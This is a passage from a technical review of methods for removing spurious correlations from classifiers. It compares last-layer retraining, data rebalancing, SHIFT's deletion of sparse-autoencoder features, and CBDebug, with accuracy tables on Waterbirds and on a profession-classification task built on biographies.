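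The refitted layer can still depend on the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted a layer for nine broad ImageNet categories, using photographs with swapped backgrounds. Predictions then matched the background instead of the object on 11.2% of test images, down from 14.8%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

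### Why the balance matters

Some later studies reported gains from refitting on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training data, which would remove the need to know the cue. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, concluded that the gains came mainly from better balance after all.

They first suspected neural collapse, but found no strong evidence of it on the four datasets above within the usual training time, even though they used the same types of network. In neural collapse, the training images of a class all have nearly the same features. The original layer might then learn little about the rare groups, and held-out images would supply what was missing.

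They then varied the balance of the training and held-out sets separately, keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting helped significantly only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was worse balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the refitted layer's worst-group accuracy closely followed that of a whole network trained at the same balance (correlation above 0.9).

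Automatic feature reweighting, which seems to work without group labels, improves the balance indirectly. Within a class, it weights each held-out image in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the original network's probability for the correct class and γ is a constant that the engineer chooses. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Images that break the pattern tend to have a low p, so they gain influence.

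These results suggest that fitting an elastic-net layer to the original training data will not remove a spurious correlation, because the data are still unbalanced. The engineer can still use the sparse layer to identify which cue to balance.

### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

Sometimes balanced data do not exist because the cue and the class always occur together. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created such a case in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could fit it perfectly by learning gender instead of profession.

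Their procedure, SHIFT, relies on a person's judgement instead of labels:

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy.
2. Inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

SHIFT's features are dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders at many points in a small language model, Pythia-70M, so SHIFT edits the inside of the network as well as the final classifier's input. Step 1 estimates how much the loss would change if a feature were set to zero. In a linear decision layer, γ gives the exact change in the margin between two classes. Inside the network, a feature's effect passes through later layers, so the researchers approximate it from gradients.

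They found 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's gender column shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, and 50% would mean no connection.

| Classifier | Profession correct (%) | Matches gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
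| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT performed nearly as well as the classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data itself. Marks and colleagues also tried it with ordinary neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons. Sparse layers on raw features may have the same problem, since a person can delete a cue only after recognizing it.

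The paper presents SHIFT as a way to remove cues that nobody knows in advance. The experiment does not test this, because the researchers who judged the features already knew that gender was the cue. A better test would use judges who know only that the task is to identify a profession.

Later work has partly replaced the human judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test for autoencoders and used a language model to filter the features. Scores before and after filtering correlated at 0.81, so the filter seems to have had a limited effect on the ranking. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialized for the subject and reported a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for a general one. However, it chose the features by their effect on balanced data. The 76.0% matches the figure Marks and colleagues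 obtained with human judgement, so part of the gain may come from how the features were chosen.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for spurious cues in how fine-tuning changes a network's weights. The directions in which the weights changed most are the candidates, and a person decides which to remove. The paper proves that this method can recover a spurious cue without labels, but the proof guarantees nothing when its assumptions fail, for example when the correlation is natural.

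### When deletion fails

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested deletion by having six people mark the spurious concepts in PIP-Net, which uses learned image parts, and in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which uses named concepts scored by CLIP. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Treatment | PIP-Net (%) | Post-hoc concept model (%) |
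|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 25.8 |
| Marked concepts removed | 74.4 | 13.9 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4 | 51.9 |

Removing concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but made the concept model worse on average, though the concept model's results varied widely between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net had 100 to 200, while the concept model had only 10 to 30 and had come to depend on the background instead of the bird. A decision layer with five features per class carries the same risk, since deleting one feature can remove much of the evidence for the class.

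After ordinary retraining, the layer could still use the background cue through other concepts. When users removed concepts such as "harbor" and "lake", the retrained layer gave a high weight to "water", and when they removed "forest" and "tree", it used "bamboo" instead. Any concept that revealed the background still helped predict the labels in the training data. Raw features can replace one another in the same way, and the replacement would be harder to notice without names.

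CBDebug, the researchers' method, uses the deleted concepts to rebalance the data. It pairs each image's scores for those concepts with its class, then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the classes. A small classifier estimates the probability η that a pair comes from the shuffled set, and the image gets the weight η/(1 − η). A water bird on a beach, which is typical of the real data, might have an η of 0.3 and a weight of about 0.4, while a water bird on grass might have an η of 0.9 and a weight of 9. CBDebug also blends pictures of the deleted concepts into images with low weights. For the concept model, reweighting without this blending did at least as well, with 55.6%.

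People can therefore mark features, rather than label every image, to supply the balance that refitting needs. The gains are uncertain because the concept model's 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16 points between sessions. The method also treats a concept as spurious for all classes or for none, although water may be a bad reason to predict "snorkel" and a good one to predict "lakeside".

Deletion has a further drawback when one feature responds to both the cue and the object. *NeuronTune* (2025) analyses this case with a simple model in which each neuron is the sum of a genuine and a spurious part. It recommends suppressing the neurons whose spurious part keeps pushing towards the same answer after the correlation has broken. This removes their genuine part too, so the benefit depends on whether other neurons can compensate. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation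 Neutralization* (2025) aims for a much smaller change, using the activations and gradients for one class to find a single connection to edit. It needs no group labels.

Changing the decision layer cannot supply information that the features lack. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on coloured digits, in which each class had its own colour. When the colour matched the class in 80% of the training images, refitting gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%. When it always matched, refitting raised the accuracy from zero to only 77.3%. On Waterbirds, an extractor trained from scratch reached 53.9% after refitting, compared with 92.9% for one pretrained on ImageNet. When the features are this poor, an engineer needs a better extractor before editing the layer can help much.
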